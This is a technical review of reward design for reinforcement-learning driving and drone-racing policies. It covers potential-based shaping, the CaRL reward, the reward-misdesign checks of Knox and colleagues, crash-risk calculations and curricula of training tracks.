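The progress reward in racing has almost the potential-based form, but designers deliberately keep the final term. Without discounting, the return is p(end) − p(start), and this difference is the only incentive to drive. Full potential-based shaping would cancel it, along with the hints for completed laps, since a lap returns the car to where it started. A designer who uses potential-based hints therefore still needs an original reward that ranks the driving correctly without the hints, such as a point for each completed lap.

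### What the theorem does not guarantee

Potential-based hints do not correct a bad reward. In the earlier hairpin example, the car that crossed the grass earned 187 points, and the car that stayed on the road earned 150. With these hints added, the car that crossed the grass would still lead by 37 points.

The theorem also doesn't establish how close training will come to the best policy. A policy that crashes on one lap in twenty falls short of the best return by the same amount with or without the hints. Whether training improves on that policy depends on the algorithm and the amount of practice.

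Even ideal hints can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko tested a program that had to cross a 25-by-25 grid between opposite corners. They set each square's potential to the best return obtainable from it, so every correct move earned zero and every wrong move earned less. When the program's initial estimates of return were all zero, it learned quickly, though its performance took a long time to settle. With initial estimates of −1 or 1, it had still not converged after 100,000 training steps.

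Individual hints can also have the wrong sign. A car 500 metres along the track, travelling at 30 metres per second with ten time steps a second, advances 3 metres per step. With γ = 0.99, its hint is 0.99 × 503 − 500 = −2.03. The hint is negative despite the car's good progress because discounting takes away about 5 points of potential and the car gains only 3. Standing still would give −5, so driving still scores higher, but early in training the algorithm may not have tried both.

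Using the negative of the remaining distance as the potential creates the opposite problem, in which standing still or even reversing slowly earns a positive hint. Müller and Kudenko show that a continuous potential can't in general avoid both errors. They propose adding a constant to the potential in every state that does not end the episode. This helped in their experiments, but it can distort the hint on the last step. The distortion matters most when episodes are short or some endings are much better than others.

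The theorem also does not guarantee that a policy will work on an unseen track, because it applies only to returns in the training environment. The right-turning car in the first section could score as well in training as a car that followed the road. The hints shift both returns equally, so the two policies would still be tied.

### How a dense reward taught cars to wait at green lights

Road-driving rewards are often plain sums of dense terms, a practice that Knox and colleagues examined critically in a 2023 survey. One example is the reward for Roach, a 2021 policy that *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) calls the most popular reinforcement-learning planner for CARLA. At each step, Roach receives reward for being close to a desired speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules compute from the traffic situation.

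At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full reward for speed. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Jaeger and colleagues found that after about 2 million time steps of training, a policy would keep the car at the line when the light turned green and wait for the next red.

Suppose the light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5, and the speed term gives 1 point per second at the desired speed, which is zero at a red light, and nothing for standing at a green light. A car that never moves then earns 30 of the 35 points in each cycle, with little risk of a collision. A policy that hasn't yet learned to cross a junction may well earn less by driving on.

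In many training runs the policy eventually stopped waiting, but it still drove more slowly than usual towards green lights. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second before the junction and sped up to 5 after it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that slowing down raised its chance of getting a red light.

Targets computed by rules can also limit how well a policy drives. Roach's reward trains the car to drive at most 6 metres per second (about 22 km/h), while other vehicles in the current version of the benchmark reach 80 km/h. Roach also ends an episode when the car gets 3.5 metres away from a lane chosen in advance. The policy therefore can't choose its own lane to suit the traffic, and it often collided with other cars while changing lanes at the prescribed places.

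### CaRL's reward for completing the route

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a reward built on a single quantity:

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in one time step. Each p is a *soft penalty*, a factor between 0 and 1 that equals 1 when the car obeys the corresponding rule. T is a *terminal penalty*, which applies only when an infraction ends the episode.

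On a 1-kilometre route with ten steps a second, a car at 8 metres per second covers 0.8 metres per step and earns 0.08 points. If it exceeds the speed limit by 4 kilometres per hour, the speeding factor is 0.5 and it earns 0.04. The soft penalties in CARLA are:

- Wrong side or pavement: the factor is 0.
- Distance from the lane centre: the factor falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking, except in junctions.
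- Speeding: the factor falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 kilometres per hour above it.
- Near collision: the factor is 0.5 for the next 500 steps if the car would hit something within a second at current speeds.
- Discomfort: the factor falls towards 0.5 as the car breaks more of six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning. It also lasts 500 steps.

Major infractions end the episode: collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing almost still for more than 90 seconds. The penalty T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the others. The team kept T small because a large penalty would discourage an untrained policy from driving at all. Fuchs and colleagues found that a large fixed penalty for hitting walls made their car stand still.

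The main loss from a crash is therefore the reward the car can no longer earn. At a steady 8 metres per second and the γ of 0.99 that the team used, the second half of that 1-kilometre route is worth about 8 points, so a crash halfway loses the car about 9 points, while one in the last few metres loses it little more than 1.

CaRL's reward multiplies progress by the soft penalties, so a car parked perfectly in its lane receives nothing. Roach adds its reward terms together, so the same car would still receive the position and heading rewards. CaRL also caps the reward for a whole route at 100 points, which prevents a policy from collecting unlimited reward by repeating a behavior.

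Jaeger and colleagues' reward still contains a hint, the lane-centre factor, which specifies how the car should drive as well as where it should go. They included it because the policy otherwise ignored lanes and treated the whole road surface as one space.

### Batch size and the case for dense rewards

The team compared the two rewards on a CARLA benchmark of 36 routes, each 1 to 2 kilometres long with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. The policies received a map of their surroundings drawn from the simulator's exact data, so they did not have to recognise cars or lanes in camera images. The *driving score* is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a factor for each infraction.

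Both policies learned with PPO. PPO's *mini-batch size* is the number of recorded time steps used in each update of the network. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the driving score over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum of dense terms) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (route completion) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

At the standard size of 256, the dense reward won by 13 points. This supports the usual argument for dense rewards, that frequent feedback makes it easier to work out which actions were good. *DriveMind* (2025), which compares 15 methods in one CARLA town, also supports this. Policies trained with only binary penalties barely moved, while a hand-tuned sum of terms produced moderate speeds but many collisions.

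With the larger mini-batch, the Roach policy stood still on many routes, collecting good rewards for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more data makes the updates less noisy, and that noise had helped the policy escape poor local optima.

Slow learning could also be part of the explanation. The team enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as much driving before each round of updates. If total driving stayed at 10 million steps, as the published settings suggest, the policy received only about a quarter as many updates. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer, which looks more like unfinished learning than being permanently stuck. A longer run with the Roach reward would help distinguish the two explanations.

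When each reward is used with the mini-batch size that suits it better, CaRL leads by 4 points, 38 to 34, which is less than the spread between Roach's training runs. The stronger argument for the simple reward is that it allows more training, because large mini-batches let many simulators collect data in parallel. The team used this to train on 300 million time steps with a mini-batch of 16,384, which took a week on one machine with eight GPUs.

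The driving score rose to 64, from 31 for a comparable policy trained for 10 million steps with a mini-batch of 1,024. The paper's headline lead of 42 points over Roach compares this large run with a Roach policy trained for 10 million steps with its original settings, so the lead reflects much more than the choice of reward.

CaRL also scored 2 points more than PlanT, a policy trained by imitation. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner with advance information about which dangerous situation is coming, scored higher than both, at 73. CaRL's most common failures were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind by cars that ran red lights.

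### When a sum of terms works better

nuPlan, a second simulator, replays 15-second scenes from recorded traffic. Here the team had to change the reward. A car could finish its route before the 15 seconds were up, after which it had nothing more to earn and no reason to avoid a crash. Policies drove aggressively as a result. The team therefore gave 40 per cent of the weight to the original reward and 60 per cent to a constant bonus for each step without a terminal infraction. With 150 steps in a scene, the bonus is 0.4 points a step, or 60 points for surviving the whole scene.

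After 500 million training steps, CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 when other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and 90.6 when they reacted to the car. Diffusion Planner, the best earlier policy that relied on learning alone, scored 89.6 and 82.7. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored higher than both, with 92.8 and 92.1.

A version of CaRL with a more conventional reward beat them all. nuPlan's score adds up route completion, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, so the team added these terms in the reward in the same proportions instead of multiplying them. The new policy scored 93.9 and 93.1. It also trained for twice as many steps (1 billion), so the reward may not account for the whole gain of about 2.5 points.

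The same sum made driving worse in preliminary CARLA experiments, because a stationary car still earned the speed, comfort and time-to-collision rewards. In nuPlan, the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed, and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops, so a policy can't easily learn to stand still. Whether a sum of dense terms creates a poor local optimum therefore depends on how episodes start and what the other vehicles do, as well as on the formula.

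Rewards with many terms can also scale to very long training. Jaeger and colleagues note that GIGAFLOW, a system trained by self-play, scored 93.8 in nuPlan's reactive traffic. Its training took about 1 trillion steps and randomly varied the weights of the reward terms.

Researchers have kept using dense sums since CaRL. The reward in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), also for CARLA, combines progress with penalties for lane position, heading, speed and several infractions, then subtracts 500 for each collision and adds 200 for reaching the goal. It measures progress as the change in position along the route, so a car that reverses loses the reward it earned for covering that distance.

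The algorithm may matter as well. PPO learns from sums of reward over many steps, which suits a reward with few local hints. Jaeger and colleagues caution that SAC, which relies more on step-by-step predictions, might not work well with their reward, but they did not test this. They also did not test CaRL in new towns. Both benchmarks allow training in the test towns, so CaRL's scores do not show how a policy trained with the simpler reward would drive on unfamiliar roads.

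## Checking how much crash risk a reward accepts

Every driving reward sets a trade-off between crash risk and other gains, whether or not its designer calculated it. Suppose a crash loses 100 points and braking late for a bend gains 5. Braking late then raises the average return as long as it causes a crash less than one time in twenty, so training will tend to produce it. The reward in effect accepts any crash risk below 5% for braking late, and an engineer can calculate this limit before training.

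In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues set out eight checks for a reward and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They tried to reconstruct the whole reward for ten of these papers, mostly by writing to the authors.

### The eight checks

1. Mark every term that pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome. Each one needs a safe method, such as potential-based shaping, or a good argument that it does no harm.
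2. Take two drives that everyone would rank the same way, and check that the better one has the higher return.
3. Calculate the crash probability at which driving is no longer worth more than staying put, and compare it with the risk people would accept.
4. Look for loopholes. Take a drive that includes some unwanted behaviour, change it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compare the two returns.
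5. Look for missing outcomes. If nothing in the reward measures comfort, violent braking costs nothing.
6. Look for outcomes that count twice. A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both charge for the same dented bumper.
7. Ask whether anyone adjusted the reward because a policy trained badly on it.
8. Write down the reward, the discount factor, the termination rules and the length of a time step. Writing them out can expose mistakes.

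Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the first four checks as a fault and failing any of the rest as a warning. In the final journal version, they also count a missing outcome as a fault. They meant the loophole check mainly for behaviour a trained policy has already shown, but a designer can also run it on imagined drives, such as the shuttling car in the previous section.

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping. Their rewards encouraged staying near the lane centre, steering straight or not changing lanes, but such hints can be wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The team studied eight of the 13 papers closely, and none of those eight separated the hints from the reward for the outcome.

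Tuning by trial and error was just as common. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the policy drove acceptably. This can overfit the reward to one algorithm, training time and set of roads, leaving its effects under other conditions unknown. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error legitimate for tuning hints that the designer keeps separate from the real reward, and for correcting a reward that turns out to measure the wrong outcome.

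The weights can be learned instead of tuned by hand. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes learning the weights for collisions and overtaking in Gran Turismo 7 to make a racing policy more aggressive or more timid. Knox and colleagues point out that a learned reward also needs checking.

### A parked car and a crash halfway

For the ranking check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its route and then crashes. They presumed that everyone concerned would prefer the parked car. They left out discounting because they regard it as part of the training method rather than the task.

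Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. The table shows three of those seven, followed by the two that ranked the drives correctly. The first row shows the reward published with the CARLA simulator. CIRL is a camera-based policy trained in CARLA, and LeTS-Drive steers a car slowly through a crowd.

| Reward | Parked | Crash halfway | Completed trip |
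|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| CIRL (2018) | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout in CARLA (2019) | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 |

The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre, so a car that crashes halfway along a 1-kilometre route has gained 500 points for distance. Speed adds 3 points and leaving the lane at the crash subtracts 2. The total collision damage subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car regains by driving 0.02 millimetres. CIRL's penalty for hitting another vehicle is larger, at 100 points, but at 60 km/h the car gains 60 points every tenth of a second, so it makes up the penalty in 0.17 seconds.

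In both cases, the driving reward grows with the length of the trip, but the crash penalty doesn't. If the reward is 1 point per metre and the crash penalty is C points, crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked on any route longer than 2C metres. A penalty that is large enough for a short test road can therefore be too small for a long one.

Discounting doesn't fix a reward of this kind. The penalty comes at the end of the drive, so discounting shrinks it at least as much as it shrinks the points earned on the way. Points that outweigh the penalty without discounting therefore still outweigh it with discounting.

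Comparing other pairs of drives can expose other faults. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. A reward for the share of the route covered gives both the same average, although the team would much rather use the taxi that cancels. Abouelazm and colleagues recount a case in which an obstacle blocks the road and every second of waiting is penalized. After a long enough wait, the total waiting penalty exceeds the penalty for driving into the obstacle. The intersection reward subtracts 0.01 points per 0.2-second step and 10 points for a collision, so it reaches that point after 200 seconds. Its episodes last at most 60 seconds, so the fault would appear only if someone extended them.

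The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues found no other framework for validating driving rewards, and it calls some of the checks impractical to do by hand in complex traffic. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes automating part of the work. The designer writes the reward as an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and a program called UPPAAL analyzes it together with a model of the vehicle. One query checks whether other rewards can ever make up for losing the safety reward. If they can, the program returns a counterexample, so the designer can correct the formula before training.

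### The success rate at which driving breaks even

A reward can rank the parked car above the crash and still accept a great deal of risk. The risk check asks how often a trip must succeed before driving is worth as much as staying parked. At this *indifference point*, the success probability p satisfies

G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

where G is the return of each drive. Rearranging gives

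p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

If the returns are −5 for parking, 10 for a successful trip and −10 for a crash, the indifference point is p = 5/20 = 0.25. Driving then has a higher expected return than parking as long as more than one trip in four succeeds. Abouelazm and colleagues note that a penalty set by hand is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of all the other terms. The indifference point makes a crash penalty easier to judge because it accounts for those terms and expresses the result as a probability.

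For the intersection reward, p = 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. It favours crossing even if the car crashes on nearly one crossing in six. LeTS-Drive has the strictest reward of the nine, because its crash penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. Its p is 0.962, which allows one crash in about 26 trips. (The paper's appendix prints a return of −515.71 for the crash, but the formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure produces the published p.)

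Knox and colleagues convert these probabilities into distance. At the indifference point the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for each crash, plus half a trip on the drive that ends in the crash:

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

LeTS-Drive's trips are about 40 metres long, so its reward accepts one crash per 1.02 kilometres. The intersection reward accepts one per 0.11 kilometres.

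The human comparison was the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17, multiplied by 37 to estimate their rate when over the legal alcohol limit. All nine rewards would favour a policy that crashes this often, and even LeTS-Drive's would favour one that crashes 2,000 times as often.

The exact ratio is uncertain. The conversion multiplies by trip length, and both of the stricter rewards come from tasks only 20 to 40 metres long, where every metre is difficult. The human figures cover ordinary driving and include only crashes reported to the police. But even if LeTS-Drive's p applied to a 1-kilometre trip, the result would be about 26 kilometres per crash, still roughly 80 times worse than the teenage driver.

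The time limit also affects the accepted crash probability. LeTS-Drive gives no points for arriving, so even a completed trip has a negative return, and the only reason to drive is that waiting loses more points. Knox and colleagues count the parked car's penalty over the full 120 seconds. A 60-second limit would cut that penalty from 120 points to 60 and the accepted crash probability from 3.8 to 1.2 per cent, with no change to the crash penalty.

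A more recent reward for road driving gives very different results on the two arithmetic checks. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in chunks of 32 steps, or 3.2 seconds. If the car hits something or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, the return for the whole chunk is −5, whatever the car had earned in it. Standing still returns roughly zero, so it always ranks above crashing. But if a perfect step earns 1 point, a perfect chunk is worth about 27.5 with the discount factor of 0.99. Within one chunk, p is then only 5/32.5, or 0.15, so moving beats standing still unless it ends in a crash more than about 85 per cent of the time.

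None of this determines what level of risk is right. Human crash rates give a rough bound, and Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A crash with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing someone would therefore cost $11,600 for the risk of death alone, and the designer could compare this with the value of the passengers' time without inventing weights.

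### Large penalties can teach the car not to move

A practical objection to requiring a realistic crash penalty is that a heavy penalty can teach an untrained policy to stand still, so it gets no practice driving. The fixed wall penalty in Gran Turismo had this effect, and CaRL's small terminal penalty was meant to avoid it.

Suppose a completed trip earns 100 points, a crash loses 1,000 and nothing else counts. Parking scores 0, so driving is better only if more than 10 trips in 11 succeed. A policy that succeeds half the time averages −450 points per trip, and training will push it towards stopping. If a crash loses only 10 points, driving is better than parking when more than 1 trip in 11 succeeds.

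Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty used early in training need not be the final one. The designer first sets the real reward, with a crash penalty that reflects the acceptable risk, then starts training with a smaller penalty and raises it to the real value as the policy improves. Once the penalty reaches that value, the earlier, smaller one no longer affects which policy is best. Another remedy is to start with a policy that can already drive reasonably well.

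This reply seems right, because the objection concerns how to train a policy and the check concerns what counts as good driving. But the team did not test it and leaves a practical demonstration to future work. The penalty could still rise faster than the policy improves, which would only delay the point at which the car stops moving. According to Green and colleagues, Yu and colleagues proposed a related approach for drone flight, with two stages of training and increasing enforcement of collisions.

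### The drone racer's reward

The racing drone of Green and colleagues gives a current example of this arithmetic. The version that receives exact position data earns 1 point for each metre it moves towards the next gate and up to 1 point for passing the gate, with the full point for going through the centre. It loses 4 points if it crashes. Penalties for fast rotation and abrupt commands are small enough to ignore here.

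On an invented 40-metre lap with 8 gates, flown perfectly, the returns are:

- Completed lap: 40 + 8 = 48.
- Crash halfway: 20 + 4 − 4 = 20.
- Drone that never takes off: 0.

The crash scores higher than staying on the ground, and only a penalty above 24 would reverse the order. The camera-based version gives 0.8 points per metre and up to 4 per gate, with the same crash penalty. Its returns are at most 64 for the lap and 28 for the halfway crash, so the penalty would have to be above 32 to make crashing score lower than staying on the ground.

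Passing the ranking check would not ensure that the reward discourages risky flying. With a crash penalty of 25, the first version would still favour flying even if the drone crashed on 98 laps in 100. The penalty would have to be 4,776 to limit the accepted risk to one crash in 100 laps.

The small-scale racing reward of Evans and colleagues gives −1 for a crash and +1 for a completed lap. One version adds β points spread evenly over the lap, so a car that crashes halfway scores β/2 − 1. When β is more than 2, this is higher than the 0 that a parked car scores. With β = 0, a crash correctly scores less than parking, but the break-even crash probability p is 0.5, so driving scores more on average than parking whenever the car finishes more laps than it crashes on.

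These results are not a serious problem for a racing simulation. A simulated crash hurts nobody, and the next episode starts at once. A car that stays on the starting grid has failed at the task, and it isn't clear that anyone would prefer it to one that crashed halfway. Knox and colleagues make the same exception for one of their seven failing rewards, because it came from a racing video game and they say it should not be held to road safety standards.

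The reward also gives the drone no reason to crash when it can avoid crashing. Finishing the lap earns 28 points more than crashing halfway, and the trained policy completed its flights on all four real test tracks. The accepted risk matters when a faster manoeuvre is more dangerous. It matters more once the policy flies a real drone, since Green and colleagues note that a single crash at racing speed often destroys the drone.

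### How much risk extra speed is worth

A racing policy usually has to choose between driving safely and driving faster, not between driving and staying parked. The same method works for this choice if a slower drive replaces the parked car as the safe option.

Without discounting, a progress reward adds up to the same total over a full lap at any speed, so risking a crash to drive faster can increase the expected return only if the episode has a time limit or future rewards are discounted.

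Take episodes that last 30 seconds or until the car crashes, with 1 point per metre. At 10 metres per second the car never crashes and earns 300 points. At 12 metres per second it would earn 360, but it has a constant chance h of crashing in each second. The probability of a crash within the episode is 1 − e^(−30h), and the average distance covered is (12/h)(1 − e^(−30h)). With a crash penalty of C, the average return is therefore

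(12/h − C)(1 − e^(−30h)).

The accepted risk is the value of h that makes this equal to 300. With C = 100, h is about 0.0078 per second, because (1,538 − 100) × 0.209 is roughly 300.

| Crash penalty C | Accepted crash probability per episode | Average distance between crashes at 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 1.0 km |
| 100 | 21% | 1.5 km |
| 1,000 | 5% | 6.9 km |

A penalty of 4 has almost no effect on the accepted crash probability. With no penalty, it would still be 31 per cent, because a car that crashes loses the rest of its episode, which is worth about 180 points on average. For small risks, the accepted probability is approximately 60/(C + 180), the points gained from speed divided by the total points lost in a crash. To bring it down to 1 per cent, the penalty C has to be about 5,800.

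If a crash doesn't end the episode, only the small penalty discourages crashing. A car that could carry on at full speed after each crash would gain 60 points from driving faster and lose 4 per crash, so it could crash 15 times in 30 seconds before the penalties outweighed the gain.

The traffic simulation in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) uses both arrangements. The penalty for hitting another vehicle is k(1 + 0.1v) points, where v is the speed in metres per second and k is a random number between 0 and 1. The collision ends the drive only if k is at least 0.5. At 10 metres per second, a car with k = 0.4 loses 0.8 points, a little more than the reward for three waypoints, and keeps driving. A car with k = 0.6 loses 1.2 points and everything it could have earned later. Sisask et al. varied k because they wanted a mixture of driving styles in the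 simulated traffic.

Without a time limit, the discount factor determines how much future reward the car loses by crashing. Suppose the same car makes ten decisions a second with C = 100. With γ = 0.99, the reward accepts a crash rate of about 0.010 per second at 12 metres per second, or a 26 per cent chance of a crash over 30 seconds. With γ = 0.999, the rate falls to 0.0018 per second, or about 5 per cent. In this example, raising γ reduces the accepted risk as much as a tenfold increase in the crash penalty would.

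### Why the bargain may not hold on a new track

These calculations give the highest crash risk at which driving faster still increases the expected reward. The policy's actual crash risk can differ because it depends on the track. The policy learns which speeds earn more reward at the crash rates on its training tracks, and it may keep driving at those speeds on a track where they are much more dangerous.

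Suppose C = 100 and driving at 12 metres per second causes a crash in 5 per cent of episodes on the training track. The average return is 346, well above the 300 for driving slowly, so training favours the higher speed. On a new track with tighter bends, the same speed causes a crash in 40 per cent of episodes. The average return there is 242, so driving slowly now earns more reward. A policy that still drives at 12 metres per second on the new track has failed to generalise.

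A larger penalty may not prevent this, just as it would not have helped the right-turning car in the first section. If the car never crashes at 12 metres per second on the training track, the policy earns 360 points whether C is 4 or 1,000,000.

Training on several tracks can include some crashes, but the policy is then optimised for the average risk across those tracks. Suppose 99 of 100 training tracks are safe at 12 metres per second, and on the last one the car always crashes after 5 seconds. A policy that could recognise the dangerous track would slow down only there, but one that can't tell the tracks apart has to choose a single speed for all of them. Driving fast gains 60 points on each of the 99 safe tracks and loses 240 plus the crash penalty C on the other, so it has the higher average return unless C is more than 5,700. With a penalty of 1,000, the policy would drive fast and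 crash in 1 per cent of its training episodes. On new tracks that all resembled the dangerous one, it would crash every time.

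## Choosing the training tracks

A policy trained on a single track meets the same bends in the same order on every lap, so it can earn the full reward either by learning how to respond to the road ahead or by learning one path that fits that track. Only testing it on a new track shows which it has learned. Most of the direct tests come from drone racing, in which a small four-rotor aircraft flies through a series of gates as fast as it can.

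### What a policy learns from one track

Green and colleagues trained each drone policy on one track and then tested the effects of small changes. At each step, the policies received the drone's speed and orientation, its previous command, and the corner positions of the next two gates.

The team took a policy trained on a track called Figure8 and added a gate on the path it already flew, so the drone didn't need to change course. It cleared the extra gate, then became unstable and crashed. The extra gate had changed the policy's observations, because the next gate was now closer than it had ever been at that point of the lap. A policy that had learned to fly through whatever gate comes next should have handled the change.

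The drone mentioned earlier that turned right on a new course had trained on a track called BigS, where the first turn goes right. The new course, Kidney, needed a left turn.

During training, a network called the critic predicts the return. The team plotted its predictions for different positions around the first gate of a track called SplitS, holding the observation fixed. For the single-track policy, the predicted return was high only in one narrow corridor, while for a policy trained on many tracks it was high across a broad region leading through the gate. This is consistent with a memorised path, but it is weaker evidence than the crashes, because the critic does not fly the drone and its training probably included few positions outside the corridor.

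Training on several tracks one after another does not solve the problem. Green and colleagues trained one policy on four tracks in turn, for 125 million time steps each. The policy learned each track, but its success rate on earlier tracks fell to zero as soon as training moved on and never recovered. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Collecting flights on many tracks at the same time prevents it, because every network update then uses data from all of them.

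### A car that learned from one circuit

Simulated cars did better in *Formula RL*, where policies trained on the Aalborg circuit could finish laps of new tracks, but those trained on the Michigan near-oval could not. The choice of track probably explains much of the difference, since only Aalborg gave the car practice at both tight corners and fast stretches. The four drone tracks above are also very short, with laps of about 2 to 5 seconds, so each offers fewer situations to learn from.

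The policy's inputs may also affect transfer. Remonda and colleagues trained three versions of the Aalborg policy, all of which received the 19 range readings to the track edge. The simplest version also received the car's distance from the centre line. The second used a racing line from a hand-written driving program instead, and the third added the curvature of that line at 20, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. All three finished both new tracks, and the simplest was the fastest on the Forza track, at 103 seconds against 109 and 107. The racing line and the curvature were therefore not necessary for transfer. The range readings are more likely to explain it, because they describe the nearby road in the same way on every track. The curvature input requires somebody to record a slow lap first, so a policy that uses it is not driving a completely unknown track.

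The result also depends on the selection rule mentioned earlier: the team kept the fastest version on Aalborg that could also finish the other two tracks. For the policy with the most inputs, that version lapped Aalborg in 70.6 seconds. The fastest version overall took 63.4 seconds, but the selection rule implies that it failed to finish at least one of the other tracks. If the team had kept the fastest version, it would have seen much less transfer. *Formula RL* is therefore more consistent with the drone tests than its main result suggests. Training on one varied circuit can teach a policy some general driving, but the policy can lose this skill as it specialises, and the loss won't show up in lap times on that circuit.

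### Random tracks that become harder

The most direct way to prevent memorisation is to generate a new track for each attempt. The difficulty is that an untrained policy crashes almost at once on a demanding track, so it gets little useful practice. Song, Steinweg and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the difficulty follow the policy's performance:

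1. Place a gate, then place the next one at a random distance, direction and angle from it, within set limits. Repeat until the track is long enough.
2. Begin with limits so narrow that every track is nearly a straight line.
3. Train on up to 100 tracks in parallel and record the share of flights that end in a crash.
4. Once this share is low enough, widen the limits so that the tracks can bend and climb more.

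The team also tried a *safety reward*, which penalises the drone for approaching a gate off-centre. The penalty grows as the drone gets closer to the gate. The team then tested three policies on 1,000 new random tracks of full difficulty.

| Safety reward | Difficulty adapted to the policy | Crashes on 1,000 tracks |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 71 |
| No | Yes | 47 |
| Yes | Yes | 26 |

Adapting the difficulty cut crashes by about a third, and adding the safety reward cut the remaining crashes by nearly half. The best policy completed 97.4 per cent of the tracks. The team didn't try the safety reward without adaptation, so we can't tell from the table whether it would have worked as well alone. Each set-up also has only one crash count, and another training run might give a different one.

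In a second experiment, the team started from one known track and moved its gates at random. The safety reward cut the crash rate from 2.5 per cent to 0.8 or 0.6 per cent, depending on how far from the gate it took effect. Lap time on the original layout rose from 8.32 seconds to 8.42 or 8.48, an increase of 1 to 2 per cent. The drone also passed about 0.95 metres from the edge of the gates instead of 0.67. This wider margin leaves room for error when the track changes, whereas a policy on a fixed track can fly closer to a gate because what follows is always the same.

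In the same experiment, a policy that could see only the next gate was almost as fast on the fixed track as one that could see two, at 8.20 seconds against 8.14. When the gates moved, the policy that could see one gate crashed on 23 per cent of tracks, and the policy that could see two crashed on 2.5 per cent. The first policy had presumably memorised where the following gate would be on the fixed track.

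The 97.4 per cent figure is fair in one respect, because the team chose its policies on a separate set of 100 tracks. But the same generator produced all the training and test tracks. Song and colleagues therefore showed that a policy can handle new tracks of a familiar kind, not that it can race on any track.

### A timetable for difficulty in simulated car racing

Engineers can also decide in advance when training gets harder. Banerjee, Ray and Campbell (2023), in *Improving Environment Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Autonomous Racing*, used CarRacing, a simple driving game seen from above, and added obstacles to the road. Their hand-made schedule increased the sharpness of the bends and the number of obstacles in four stages. For comparison, a search program tried 19 schedules that switched stages at different times, each requiring a full training run, and kept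 the one that gave the highest reward.

| Training | Average reward | Road tiles covered | Collisions per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest setting only | 368 | 159 | 1.5 |
| Hand-made timetable | 667 | 230 | 0.45 |
| Timetable found by search | 696 | 248 | 1.1 |

These averages come from 500 test tracks, some harder than anything in training. Both timetables beat training on the easiest setting. The search raised the reward a little further, but the number of collisions more than doubled.

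This could happen because the extra tiles were worth more than the penalty for the extra collisions. A lap has about 332 tiles worth 1,000 points in total, so each tile is worth about 3 points, and each collision deducts 50. Compared with the hand-made timetable, the searched one gained about 54 points from 18 extra tiles and lost about 32 from extra collisions. The search worked as designed, but a program that chooses training tracks by their effect on reward will accept more crashes if the reward gained elsewhere outweighs the penalty. Banerjee and colleagues ran only one training seed for each method, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

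### Letting a second learner design the tracks

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Environment as Policy*, used a second learning program to choose the tracks for a racing drone. One hundred simulated drones start on copies of the same eight-gate oval. After every 100 updates of the racing policy, the second program receives the layout of each track and how far from the centre of each gate the drone passed. It can then shift each gate by up to 1 metre horizontally and 20 centimetres vertically, and turn it by up to 6 degrees. The changes accumulate, so the tracks gradually become less like the oval and less like one another.

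The designer has its own reward, which favors tracks that are hard but not the hardest. Rewarding difficulty alone would encourage impossible tracks, and rewarding successful flights would encourage easy ones. The team ranks the 100 tracks from 1 (easiest) to 100 (hardest) by the number of gates that the drone passed. Tracks in the harder half, except the hardest tenth, earn the full reward R. The reward decreases on either side of this range, and the tracks ranked 25th and 95th each earn R/2. If a track yields no successful flight in three evaluations in a row, the program resets it to the oval.

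The finished policy flew all six of the team's test tracks without a crash. People had designed these tracks, and most had a different number of gates from the oval. A policy trained with gates moved at random within the same limits could fly only two of the six, and one trained on the unchanged oval could fly none.

A track designer with a badly chosen reward can make training worse. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) tested an earlier method, PAIRED, on simulated cars in CarRacing. PAIRED trains two drivers on each track and rewards the designer with the second driver's return minus the first driver's. The designer gets no reward for an impossible track, because both drivers fail. In theory, the designer should therefore produce tracks that are difficult but drivable for the first driver, which is the one the engineer keeps.

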